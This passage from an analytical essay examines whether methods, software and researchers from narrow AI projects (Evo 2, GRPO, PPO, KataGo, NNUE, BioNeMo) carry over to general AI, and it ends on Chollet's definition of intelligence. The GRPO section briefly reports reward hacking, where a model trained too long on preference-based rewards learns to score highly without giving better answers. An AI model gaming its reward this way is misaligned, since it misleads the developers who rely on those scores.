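Perplexity measures how uncertain the network is about the next letter. Lower is better, and guessing at random among the four letters of DNA would give 4. The convolutional networks also had five attention layers each, so the table compares mixed networks with pure attention and doesn't show that attention is useless. Replacing most of the attention layers with convolutions clearly helped, while the type of convolution made less difference.

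StripedHyena 2 also trained 1.2 to 2.9 times faster than a transformer the team had optimised for the same GPUs. This is far less than the 160-fold speed-up that *CodonMoE* reports for HyenaDNA. The StripedHyena 2 figure covers a range of sequence lengths and complete training steps, which include much work unrelated to attention. It is probably a better guide to how much time a developer would save on a large run.

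Ku and colleagues present the design as an architecture for sequence models in general. They argue that it does especially well on data split into single bytes or characters, and they expect it to lead to new applications. Evo 2's input format makes this plausible. *Benchmarking genomic foundation models for binary classification of gene fusion breakpoints* explains that Evo 2 converts each DNA letter into the number that computers use for the same character in ordinary text. A byte-level language model could take in English in the same way.

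Ku and colleagues used DNA to compare layer patterns and test long sequences, so the case for text is weaker. They also recommend testing the arrangement of layers again for each new domain. They note that earlier alternatives to attention have struggled to replace transformers in language modelling, partly because those alternatives saved time only on very long sequences, where their quality was worst.

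People who build general systems helped write the paper, including employees of the chip maker NVIDIA and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI who was an independent researcher at the time. Their involvement shows how easily knowledge of an architecture could reach a general AI company, though it doesn't show that OpenAI uses this one.

### One architecture for several sciences

Some projects in 2026 trained one network on several sciences at once. *Speaking the Language of Science* (2026) presents LOGOS, which converts proteins, antibodies, small molecules, chemical reactions and materials into sequences with a shared vocabulary. One architecture, with 1 to 8 billion weights, learns from all of them. LOGOS was highly competitive on six tasks, though its developers call the project a feasibility study. In physics, the General Physics Transformer trains on a large and varied collection of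 simulations, according to *Quo Vadis?* (2026).

The way data from different sciences is converted into one format can greatly affect the results. *A foundation model for energy and radiation systems* (2026) describes a single core for problems about fluids, radiation and solid structures. While comparing it with other systems, the team found that a coordinate convention in the input conversion for one competing model changed that model's measured error more than tenfold, although the model itself stayed the same. Some apparent differences between architectures may therefore come from how developers prepared the data.

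The same team added a new reactor component by training only 2.1 percent of the network's weights, without changing any existing predictions. It also found that training on one kind of physics helps with another in some cases but not in others. A shared architecture can be useful in several sciences even when shared training does not help.

### Where specialised designs still do better

DNA has two strands, and the letters on both sides of a position carry information about it. Evo 2, like most language models, predicts the next letter in one direction only. *Transformer models in genomics* explains that Caduceus instead uses an adapted version of Mamba, another architecture for long sequences, because reading in one direction is poorly suited to DNA. Evo 2's success shows that a general design can do well without this change, though the change may still be useful.

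Specialised models still outperform more general ones in some direct comparisons. *Beyond the Black Box* tested several programs on variants of ACVRL1, a gene linked to a blood-vessel disease. The score was the probability that a program ranks a randomly chosen harmful variant above a harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. AlphaMissense, the mutation predictor built from AlphaFold, scored 0.935, and the 7-billion-weight version of Evo 2 scored 0.708.

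The comparison used only 39 variants, 11 of them probably harmless. AlphaMissense had been trained to separate harmful variants from harmless ones, whereas Evo 2 had no such training and scored each variant by how unlikely it made the DNA sequence. The result favours a specialised system but does not show that its architecture was the reason.

*From rules to foundation models* gives a similar reason for preferring specialised models to design siRNAs, short pieces of RNA that switch genes off. How well an siRNA works depends on finished RNA molecules, which models trained on RNA represent more directly than models trained on whole genomes. This advantage comes mainly from the training data, so a developer could in principle get it by training a general architecture on RNA.

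AlphaFold 3 also did worse on RNA than a specialised approach, the CASP15 competition entry AIchemy_RNA2, in which human experts helped with the predictions. It outperformed the competition's best AI-based entry on the RNA structures that both had predicted. Abramson and colleagues had only ten RNA structures available and did not report whether these differences were statistically significant.

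## Training methods and software that moved from specialised to general systems

The protein, weather and DNA predictors took much of their design from language and image models. Whether work on narrow systems advances general AI depends on transfers in the other direction. AlphaTensor's matrix multiplication algorithms may be one such transfer. Training algorithms, software and researchers have also moved from specialised projects to general ones. A transfer advances general AI only if the developers of general systems would otherwise have got the same thing later or not at all.

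### GRPO: from a mathematics model to DeepSeek-R1

Shao, Wang and colleagues published *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024. The paper presented a language model for mathematics with 7 billion weights and a new training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). By January 2025 their company, DeepSeek, had used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1, a general model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. *Nature* published the R1 work that September.

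Reinforcement learning on a language model means letting it answer questions, scoring the answers, and making the text of good answers more probable. The scores need a baseline, because a score of 0.6 may be good for a hard question and poor for an easy one. The usual algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), gets its baseline from a critic, a network that predicts reward, which DreamerV3 also uses. Shao and colleagues pointed out that the critic is typically about as large as the language model, so it uses a lot of memory and computation. They added that it is hard to train, because it must predict reward at every word piece, while usually only the last one receives a score.

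GRPO has no critic. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. The *advantage* of answer i, which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where r_i is the answer's reward, G is the number of answers and std is the standard deviation. Suppose the question is 17 × 23, and the first and last of four answers reach 391. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. Training makes every word piece in the first and last answers more likely and every word piece in the other two less likely. If only one of the four had been right, its advantage would have been 1.73 and the others' −0.58, so a rare success gets a bigger push. If all four are right, or all wrong, no answer differs from the average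 and the group teaches the model nothing.

For each answer, training then tries to increase

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − βD

Here ρ_i is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function limits how much one batch of answers can change the model. With ε at 0.2 and an advantage of +1, raising ρ_i from 1 to 1.2 improves the objective, but raising it further does not. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

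None of these terms is specific to mathematics. Only the part that produces the rewards has to be, and DeepSeek changed that part as needed. For DeepSeekMath, it was a neural network trained to score solutions. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, whose rewards came from simple rules. A program compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code on test cases, and checked that the response had the required format. For general questions, training the finished R1 also used two neural networks, one trained on 66,000 pairs of answers to score helpfulness and the other on 106,000 labelled responses to score safety.

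| | DeepSeekMath | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Model already trained on mathematics | General model, DeepSeek-V3-Base |
| Advantage formula | As above | Same |
| Source of rewards | Trained neural network | Rules |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Maximum length, in word pieces | 1,024 | 32,768, later 65,536 |
| Penalty β | 0.04 | 0.001 |

GRPO raised DeepSeekMath's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8 to 51.7 percent. R1-Zero, also trained with GRPO, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 2024 AIME. The difference between these gains is weak evidence about GRPO itself, because R1-Zero started from a different model and could write far longer answers.

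The GRPO formula works with any reward, but R1-Zero also shows how much the results depend on the reward used. The model improved at mathematics, coding and science questions, but remained weak at writing and open-ended questions. To fix this, DeepSeek added ordinary training on example answers and a further round of GRPO. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of that round's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer training on them can lead to *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to get high scores without giving better answers.

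GRPO needed little adaptation for general language models because DeepSeekMath, built on DeepSeek's coding model, was already a language model. It took in and produced text, so DeepSeek did not need new encodings like those AlphaZero needed for chess. This is good evidence that an algorithm first used for one subject can serve many, but much weaker evidence about what a chess system or a protein predictor might contribute to general systems. DeepSeek's attempt to use an AlphaZero-style tree search for R1 failed.

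The delay was also shorter than the 11 months between the two papers. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek had already used GRPO for its general models V2 and V3. V2 came out in May 2024, three months after DeepSeekMath.

Developers of general AI would probably have managed without GRPO. PPO was already in wide use for language models, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes GRPO as a PPO-inspired algorithm with a very similar loss. GRPO mainly saves memory, because developers have to keep two copies of the model instead of three. OpenAI had also used large-scale reinforcement learning for its reasoning model o1, which came out before DeepSeek's R1. Without GRPO, DeepSeek could have trained a critic or looked for another way to avoid one. Cheaper training may still have mattered a good deal to developers with less computing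 power than OpenAI.

### PPO: from simulated robots to human preferences

PPO moved further from its original use than GRPO did. John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published it in 2017 and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. A robot's actions are movements of its joints, and its reward might be the distance it walks. OpenAI later used the same algorithm to train language models, where an action is the next piece of text.

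People compare pairs of answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. PPO then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, compares the use of PPO for language models with its earlier use. Both use a critic and limit the size of each update by clipping the ratio ρ. For language models, developers add a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, and the critic is often an extra output on a language model rather than separately designed. The core algorithm stayed the same, but the reward, network and data changed. GRPO, which was used to train R1, also takes its clipped ratio from PPO, so part of R1's training method was used earlier on simulated robots.

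PPO took at most five years to move to language models. Shao and colleagues and the R1 team both cite OpenAI's 2022 work as an example of this use.

However, OpenAI wanted a reinforcement learning algorithm that worked on many problems, and simulated robots and Atari games were convenient tests, so it would be misleading to call PPO a product of narrow AI research. An organisation that wanted to train language models on human preferences could have developed PPO for that purpose or used an older algorithm, such as REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, is simpler and also works for language models.

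### Rapid: one training system for Dota 2 and a robot hand

OpenAI also reused its software for running PPO on a large scale. It had built this system, called Rapid, to train OpenAI Five, a team of five AI players for the video game Dota 2. According to OpenAI, the team started from random weights, learned entirely from self-play and used no search.

In July 2018, OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* described Dactyl, a robot hand that learned to turn a block to a requested position. The hand has 24 degrees of freedom, compared with seven for a typical robot arm. Dactyl used the same algorithm and training code as OpenAI Five, with a different architecture, hyperparameters and environment. The training code, called Rapid, ran on 6,144 processor cores and eight GPUs, and collected about 100 years of simulated experience in 50 hours.

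Most of that experience prepared the network for the real world. The simulation could not accurately reproduce friction or the soft rubber of the fingertips, so OpenAI trained the network in many simulations with randomly varied physics. Learning to turn the block in a single fixed simulation took only about three years of experience, but a network trained that way achieved a median of zero successful turns in a row on the physical hand. With the varied simulations, the median was 13 when motion sensors tracked the block and 11.5 when cameras did.

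The two uses came almost at the same time. Two days after OpenAI announced the hand, Axios' *A robot hand is a breakthrough for more capable AI* (2018) reported that the Dota players were due to face a top human team that weekend. Jonas Schneider, OpenAI's head of robotics engineering, told Axios that the scale of training was the main reason one algorithm could solve both tasks. The Dota team had also found that it mainly needed more scale, rather than the more sophisticated algorithms OpenAI had expected to need. Achieving that scale took most of the team's research effort.

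Neither Dactyl nor OpenAI Five is a general system, so Rapid mainly shows that the same software can train two very different narrow systems. Much of Rapid was probably of little use for language models, because its thousands of processor cores ran simulations, and a language model can learn from stored text. The engineers' experience of running very large training jobs may have been more useful. OpenAI described repeating this kind of project at increasing scale as its main route to artificial general intelligence, so it would have had reason to gain that experience even without Dactyl.

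Some of the know-how was specific to robots. One engineer kept getting better results than his colleagues from the same trained network because his faster laptop hid a timing bug in the software that controlled the robot hand.

### NVIDIA's shared software for biology and language

NVIDIA's BioNeMo is free software for training models of proteins, DNA and cells. It shares a great deal of code with NVIDIA's software for language models, and the first shared code came from the language software. At launch, NVIDIA described BioNeMo as an extension of NeMo Megatron, its framework for training large language models.

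*BioNeMo Framework* (St. John, Lin and colleagues, 2024) described a BioNeMo package that adapted the general frameworks NeMo and Megatron-LM for biology. Developers who downloaded BioNeMo's code could get tested versions of both frameworks with it, according to NVIDIA's *Getting Started* guide. The guide's minimal example of a new model is a classifier for MNIST digits. On 256 GPUs, the software could train a protein model with 3 billion weights on a trillion tokens, mostly single amino acids, in 4.2 days, compared with 8.8 days for DeepSpeed, a common alternative.

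NVIDIA has since reorganised the software, moving two protein models and a cell model to simpler training code, according to its *BioNeMo Framework* documentation. The overlap with language models is now even clearer. The collection of training examples, which NVIDIA's *Overview of BioNeMo* describes as being for "biomolecular and language models", includes Llama 3 and Qwen. One example in NVIDIA's *BioNeMo Recipes* trains Llama 3's architecture on OpenGenome2, the DNA data set that Evo 2 learned from.

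| Part of the software | Use |
|---|---|
| TransformerEngine, which supplies fast network layers | Protein, DNA and language models |
| FSDP, which splits a model across GPUs | Protein, DNA and language models |
| Megatron Bridge, which runs very large training jobs | Evo 2 and language models |
| Tools for reading DNA files and extracting gene transcripts | Biology only |
| Fast loading of data on single cells | Biology only |

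The biology-only parts mostly prepare data. NVIDIA's *Evo2 Recipe* includes a program that converts files of DNA sequences into Megatron's format so the general training software can use them. The recipe's list of commands describes its program for generating new DNA as "text generation".

Some code has also moved from biology into software for language models. The training code for Evo 2's StripedHyena 2 architecture is part of NeMo's library for large language models, as NVIDIA's *Hyena* guide shows. Users load the code from that library and supply a data set, though Evo 2 is the only model mentioned in the guide. NVIDIA's engineers have also cut the time for each Evo 2 training step on sequences of a million letters from 44 to 30 seconds on 256 GPUs. They did that work on models built like Evo 2, so developers of ordinary transformers may gain little from it.

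Most of this software therefore has no time lag to measure, because it was used in general AI first. A biology laboratory that uses BioNeMo mainly benefits from language-model engineering. It may contribute a little by reporting bugs or buying chips, but NVIDIA would have developed its training software for language models without this help.

### Noam Brown: from poker to reasoning models

Researchers can also carry ideas from one field to another. Noam Brown worked on poker programs at Carnegie Mellon University and later on Cicero, Meta's program for Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate. Meta announced Cicero in late 2022, and it placed in the top 10 percent of human players. At OpenAI, Brown then helped develop o1, the company's first reasoning model, released in September 2024.

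In *RL for LLMs*, a lecture at Stanford, Brown (2026) used poker to explain where reasoning models came from. Research groups entered their poker programs in a yearly competition, which became a contest to build the largest model. In 2015, his group's program, Claudico, lost to four top professionals over 80,000 hands. Brown said reasoning models offer a different way to scale, because developers can use more computation on each answer as well as on training.

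Brown seems to have carried over from poker an interest in giving a program more time to think, along with experience of making that work. He did not carry over his poker algorithms, which rely on considering every pair of cards a player could hold. Two-player Texas hold'em has only 1,326 such pairs. In an interview published as Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he said that this approach breaks down in Stratego, where each player has 40 pieces hidden from the opponent. He thought an extended version might work for Stratego but would not make a language model superhuman at competitive programming. He now considers it more valuable to work on "the very general reasoning techniques".

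OpenAI would probably have built reasoning models without Brown. He told Latent Space that he had been "convinced incorrectly that the reasoning paradigm would take a long time to figure out". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed that the company needed something like it but thought that "maybe it's not that hard". Latent Space also mentions an unconfirmed 2021 project on the same idea, reportedly involving Sutskever.

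Brown also thinks reasoning could not have come much earlier, because it depends on a capable underlying model. He doubts that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have gained much from more time to think. "If you ask a pigeon to think really hard about playing chess", he said, it won't get far. On this view, the timing depended more on progress in ordinary language models than on any idea from poker.

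Another of his recollections suggests that individual researchers can still make a difference. A colleague left for a competitor after OpenAI had discovered the approach behind o1 but before it announced the model. The colleague had not thought the new models were especially important, but after the announcement the competitor changed its whole research agenda to work on them. If people who had seen the results could underestimate them, a researcher who recognised their value early may have brought the technology forward, though it is hard to say by how much.

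Ioannis Antonoglou followed a similar path, working on AlphaGo and MuZero at DeepMind before founding the AI company ReflectionAI. In Sequoia Capital's *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou*, he recalled that DeepMind had aimed at artificial general intelligence from the start. Researchers there already saw games as part of that effort.

The same is true of most of these cases, so they are a poor guide to what a purely narrow project would contribute. DeepSeek and OpenAI were already trying to build general AI, and NVIDIA was already supplying software for it. All three had reasons to develop such methods even without working on mathematics, robots or proteins. Brown's poker research at a university comes closest to an independent narrow project, but what he carried into his later work on general AI did not include its algorithms.

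## Where methods fail to transfer, and what a transfer costs

Noam Brown's poker algorithms turned out to be of little use for language models, and some methods have failed to help even a second team working on the same kind of model. Other methods have moved between domains with little trouble, even though the no free lunch theorem seems to imply that such failures should be the rule. Under that theorem, no way of learning beats any other across all possible problems.

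### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose a problem has three inputs, and the correct label for each is either 0 or 1. A program sees the first two labels and has to predict the third. If it has seen 1 and 1, two complete labellings are still possible:

| Labelling | A rule that repeats the last label | A rule that switches |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | Right | Wrong |
| 1, 1, 0 | Wrong | Right |

If both labellings are equally likely, each rule is right half the time. This holds whichever two labels the program sees, so any rule is right for exactly four of the eight possible labellings. No rule can do better, because the visible labels carry no information about the missing one.

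David Wolpert proved a general "no free lunch" theorem in 1996. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) write in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that every learner gets 50 percent of unseen examples right when averaged over all problems with two possible labels. They add that people regularly cite such theorems to argue that each problem needs a specially designed method. If that were correct, a developer would have no reason to expect a method that works on proteins to work on weather.

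But Wolpert's average gives every labelling equal weight, and almost all labellings are random noise. Goldblum and colleagues make this precise with *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. Among all strings of the same length, at most a fraction 2^(1−k) can be compressed by k bits or more. For k = 20, that is about one string in 524,000. Real data sets can usually be compressed by far more than 20 bits.

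Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to show that labels can be compressed too. If a network gives the correct label a probability of p, a standard code can store that label in about −log₂ p bits. Storing 10,000 yes-or-no labels directly takes 10,000 bits. With a network that gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, it takes about 1,520 bits, plus the space for the compressed network and the decoding program. If the network and program take up less than the 8,480 bits saved, the labels must follow some pattern. The team found such savings on most of the tabular datasets it tried and on two image datasets.

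It also tested whether a network built for one domain could find patterns in another. It converted each row of tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts into a small image, with one pixel per column, and trained convolutional networks designed for computer vision on the images. The networks still learned, even though neighbouring pixels had no particular relation to each other, and the team proved mathematically that they would do much better than chance on new rows.

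This is a good reply to the claim that general methods are impossible. It does not show that an image network is the best choice for airline delays, or that a given method will work in a given domain, so developers have to find out by trying.

### Tree search on language

DeepSeek tried an AlphaZero-style tree search early in R1's development and gave it up. *DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons, which *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises in a case study of the project.

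One problem was the size of the search. A chess position typically has about 30 legal moves, which gives roughly 24 million possible sequences of five moves. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, like Gato's, has about 3 × 10²² possible sequences of five pieces. Most of these are nonsense that a good model would never generate, but the gap is still very large. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each node, which could leave the model stuck on an answer that was better than its close variants but not the best available.

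The other reason was that DeepSeek found it hard to train an accurate enough value model, which has to estimate how promising an unfinished answer is. When those estimates are poor, the language model learns little from the search, so AlphaZero's cycle of improvement stalls.

Later work suggests that the problem is difficult but not hopeless. *DeepSearch* (2025) describes a system that uses tree search while training a language model on problems with checkable answers. Each step in its tree adds 256 word pieces instead of one, and an answer can have at most 16,384, so no path is longer than 64 steps. The team tried step lengths from 128 to 1,024 and found that longer steps made the tree narrower and less likely to contain a correct solution. They had to choose what counts as a move, much as DeepMind did when it encoded chess and shogi for AlphaZero, but they had no game rules to define the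 moves.

### Transformer changes that failed a second test

The transformer has spread from translation to proteins, DNA and robots. Most proposed improvements to it have not spread nearly as well, even within language modelling.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) reimplemented dozens of published changes to the Transformer in one codebase at Google and tested them on the same language tasks with the same hyperparameters. Most made no meaningful difference or made performance worse. The changes that helped were usually minor, such as a different activation function, or made the network larger or slower. Several other helpful changes had originally been developed in the same codebase.

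Some changes also helped one task and hurt another. "Transparent attention", which gives later parts of the network direct access to earlier layers, slightly improved English-to-German translation but cut the score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, from 71.7 to 54.3.

To check whether it had made mistakes when rebuilding other people's work, the team wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all six confirmed that the new version was correct. The changes might also have needed different hyperparameters, which the team tested for one design, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly. Before tuning, its loss was 2.40, compared with 2.18 for the ordinary transformer. Of 25 new configurations, only two improved on 2.40, and the best reached 2.27.

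Five years later, researchers at Tencent repeated the experiment with newer modifications and larger models. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 modified networks with a standard one, all with about 1.2 billion weights. The researchers scored each network on 12 language tests and allowed for some of the 19 changes looking good by luck. Two changes clearly helped and five clearly hurt.

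The team then trained some of the networks at a larger size, with 3 billion weights. HybridNorm, one of the two changes that had worked at the smaller size, made training break down in all three attempts. The other, Softpick, still helped, but by only about one percentage point at either size. Seven promising changes, including Softpick, finished training at the larger size, and all scored above the standard network. Small gains can therefore survive an increase in scale, but a method that works at one size may fail to train at a larger one.

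Zhao and colleagues did not tune the settings for each change, and some of the changes that failed might have worked with different settings or in much larger models. Hyper-connections, for example, did badly in their tests, but the inventors of the method reported benefits in a model with 671 billion weights. Even so, a company has good reason to doubt that an improvement from a protein or chess project will help a language model until someone has tested it on one.

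### Gains that grow with scale

The benefit of a method can also depend on how much computation a developer uses. Better algorithms made language model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, according to an earlier estimate. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which algorithms were responsible.

They define the gain from a new method as a function f(C), where C is the amount of computation used with the old method. The new method reaches the same performance with C / f(C). If f(C) is always 2, for example, the new method needs half as much computation for every run, large or small.

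Most of the changes tested in small transformers improved training efficiency by a constant factor of less than 2. Combining changes gave a smaller gain than the individual results suggested. Going from an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one item at a time, to a modern transformer made training 7.9 times more efficient, whereas multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7 times.

The switch from LSTMs to transformers was different because its benefit grew with scale. In a comparison across model sizes, the transformer's advantage rose from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating to the largest training runs of 2017 gave an advantage of about 77-fold. In the team's reconstruction, 88 percent of the progress, on a logarithmic scale, came from this switch and a better balance between model size and data, which also matters more at scale.

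The experiments used networks with at most 29 million weights, so the figures for large models are extrapolated far beyond the sizes tested. If the pattern holds, a small specialised project is a poor way to find out which methods matter most for general AI. Its developers might test an architecture, see a modest gain and move on, without learning that the gain would have been ten times larger in a bigger training run.

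### What specialisation bought KataGo

A general training method may be inefficient in each domain where it works. KataGo, an open-source Go program, provides an estimate of how much computation a developer can save by adapting AlphaZero's method to one game. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reported that KataGo surpassed Facebook's ELF OpenGo after 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors. KataGo used about 1.4 GPU-years, compared with 74 for ELF, roughly a fiftyfold reduction.

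Wu removed his main changes one at a time from a two-day training run and estimated how much longer the program needed to reach the same strength without each one.

| Change | Specific to Go? | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing long and short searches | No | 1.37 |
| Forcing exploration, then removing it from the training target | No | 1.25 |
| Layers that summarise the whole board | No | 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | No | 1.30 |
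| Predicting the score and who will own each point | Yes | 1.65 |
| Extra inputs and shortcuts based on Go rules and tactics | Yes | 1.55 |

Mixing long and short searches, a method that does not depend on Go, addresses a conflict in AlphaZero's training. Long searches give better moves to imitate, but they mean fewer finished games, and each game supplies only one result. KataGo began by running 600 simulations on a quarter of its turns and 100 on the rest, an average of 225. This let it play more than twice as many games as a program that always ran 600. It trained only on the positions it had searched in full.

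KataGo's ownership predictions depend on the rules of Go, in which the player who controls more of the board wins. Suppose KataGo loses after misjudging one corner. The result alone doesn't show where the mistake was. If the network also has to predict who will own each point, its largest errors will be in that corner, and training can correct them directly. Chess has no matching target, but Wu drew the more general lesson that when a result is made up of smaller parts, it often helps to predict those parts as well.

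Multiplying the factors gives about 3.6 for the general changes and 2.6 for the Go-specific ones, or 9.1 together, which leaves a large part of the fiftyfold reduction unexplained. Wu suspected that several changes would have helped more in longer runs, and that infrastructure and implementation accounted for some of the remaining difference. He did not have the resources to rebuild DeepMind's or Facebook's set-up to check.

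On these figures, knowledge of Go saved a little more than half the computation. That matters a lot to someone with 28 GPUs, but a company with thousands can skip the specialised work and train for longer. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo's own developers later scaled up too, using over 15,000 GPU-days for its newer networks, about 29 times as much as the original run.

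### NNUE: a cheap transfer from shogi to chess

In 2018 the shogi programmer Yu Nasu introduced NNUE, a small neural network for evaluating positions. Two years later it replaced much of Stockfish's hand-written chess evaluation and made the program considerably stronger.

NNUE stands for "efficiently updatable neural network". A typical move changes only one or two pieces on the board, so most of the calculation from the previous position is still valid. In simplified form, the first layer has a list of numbers for each piece on each square, and it adds up the lists that match the current position. When a knight moves, the program subtracts the list for its old square and adds the one for its new square, instead of redoing the whole sum. This makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor in a program like Stockfish, which examines millions of positions per second.

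Chess and shogi programs already had much in common. YaneuraOu's *Stockfish NNUE* (2020), a guide by a shogi developer, explains that shogi programmers had been borrowing ideas from Stockfish's search for about five years but had to develop their own evaluation functions. For a long time, they had almost nothing to offer Stockfish in return. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, a programmer known as Nodchip put NNUE into Stockfish in 2019 as a proof of concept.

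Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced the official version in August 2020. The new evaluation played 60,000 fast games against the old one, winning 24,193, losing 8,543 and drawing the rest, a lead of about 93 Elo points. In 40,000 longer games on more processor threads, it led by 89 points.

The transfer took little work because NNUE fitted into the existing program, supplying the score that Stockfish's search needs for each position. The chess network needed new weights, but its developers could train it on evaluations of millions of positions that a chess engine had already searched. Stockfish also had a system for testing changes over tens of thousands of games. Still, the announcement credits 15 people with the code, and others with the first networks and changes to the testing system.

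NNUE's success provides little evidence about general AI. The method's main advantage depends on one move leaving most of a board unchanged, so a developer of language models would have no obvious use for it.

### The costs of a transfer

NNUE's developers had most of what they needed before they started. Other projects have had to spend far more.

| Cost | NNUE in Stockfish | A more expensive case |
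|---|---|---|
| Reward or training target | Evaluations from an existing engine | A value model for unfinished text, which DeepSeek struggled to train |
| Data or trials | Chess positions, which programs can generate | 20 billion Atari frames per game for MuZero |
| Tuning | Automatic test matches | 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, none as good as the ordinary one |
| Computing power | Ordinary processors to run the network | 74 GPU-years to train ELF OpenGo |
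| Tacit skill | Help from the shogi developers | Rebuilding a method from a paper that leaves out settings |

Several of the changes that helped Narang and colleagues came from their own codebase, where the inventors had already worked out the details. *Tacit skill*, know-how that nobody has written down, may partly explain this. Another possible explanation is that inventors keep only changes that suit the code they happen to use. In either case, another team can't count on getting the same benefit from the published description.

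The compute needed to test a method rises quickly with the size of the model. Each of Zhao and colleagues' smaller networks took about 16 hours on eight AI chips, or 128 chip-hours. A larger one, with only two and a half times as many weights, took about three days on 16 chips, or roughly 1,150 chip-hours. The team also found that measurements requiring less compute could mislead. One change raised the loss by only 2.4 percent but lowered average accuracy on the language tests by 16 percentage points. A developer of a large general model adopting a method from a small project may therefore need much more compute to test it than the inventors used to develop it.

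### Whether coding agents lower the cost

AI coding agents, which write and test software with limited supervision, could greatly reduce the engineering time that some of this work takes. The clearest indication comes from ordinary software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, into the programming language Rust. Sumner estimated that translating Bun's 535,496 lines of code would have taken a small team of engineers a full year. With a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, it took 11 days.

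Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in making the model look good. Some outside evidence suggests that the new version works. Willison (2026), a software developer, searched the copy of Claude Code on his computer and found the names of 563 source files in Rust, the new language. He concluded that Anthropic was already running the translated program on millions of devices.

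The agents needed a lot of human help. Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. About two minutes into the full run, the agents began to interfere with each other's work, and he had to change their instructions. He later ran 64 agents in parallel, with two separate reviewers checking each piece of code for mistakes. For most of the 11 days, he monitored their output and corrected the process when something went wrong.

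He also had a test suite of about a million checks that did not depend on the programming language, so the agents could find out whether their translation behaved like the original. Moving NNUE into Stockfish was a similar task, because the developers had working code to start from and could measure the result in test matches. Agents could now probably do much of that engineering in days.

For many transfers, though, writing the code is only a small part of the work. A training program can be free of bugs and still produce a poor network. Narang and colleagues found this with methods they had rebuilt correctly, as the inventors confirmed. Agents can suggest new settings and run the experiments, which may save researchers a lot of time, but each experiment still uses chips. An agent could probably have set up all 25 versions of the Universal Transformer very quickly, but someone would still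 have had to pay to train them, and none matched the original transformer.

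## Whether generality belongs to the system or to the process that built it

AlphaZero's chess network can only play chess, but the algorithm that trained it also produced players for Go and shogi. Whether DeepMind made something general therefore depends on whether one is judging the network or the algorithm. Some researchers classify AI by what the finished system can do, while others think generality, and even intelligence, belongs mainly to the process that produces the system.

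### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and that skill at a task is only a product of intelligence.

Chollet thought people confuse skill with the ability to learn because in humans they go together. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can usually learn many other things. A chess program may have got its skill in a different way. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on search and on knowledge its engineers had coded by hand. According to Chollet, the engineers had learned how to build a chess program, and neither the program nor that knowledge was useful for much beyond similar board games.

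Developers can also increase a program's skill by adding training data. Chollet's example is a program that stores a huge number of situations from a video game, each with a good action. In a new situation, it uses the action stored for the most similar old one. With enough data it would play very well, but its ability to generalise would never improve. He saw OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 program, as a similar case. It had trained on 45,000 years of play and beaten top human players, yet within days of its public release, players who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it.

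Chollet's terms fit a chess network closely, since he uses a training algorithm for games as one of his own examples.

| Chollet's term | Meaning | In the case of chess |
|---|---|---|
| Skill program | A frozen system that responds to situations in one task | The trained chess network |
| Intelligent system | Whatever produces skill programs and learns from feedback | The training algorithm and its untrained network |
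| Priors | Useful information present before training | The rules and the board encoding |
| Experience | Useful new information gained in training | Self-play games |
| Scope | The set of tasks over which one measures intelligence | Chess alone, or many games |

Once training ends, a superhuman chess network runs without the training algorithm, but it cannot acquire a new skill unless the algorithm trains it again. This is a reason to call the algorithm an intelligent system and the network merely its output, though that may seem odd.

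### Chollet's formula applied to chess

Chollet measures intelligence as an average over all the tasks in the scope. In simplified form, each task contributes

ω · θ · GD / (P + E)

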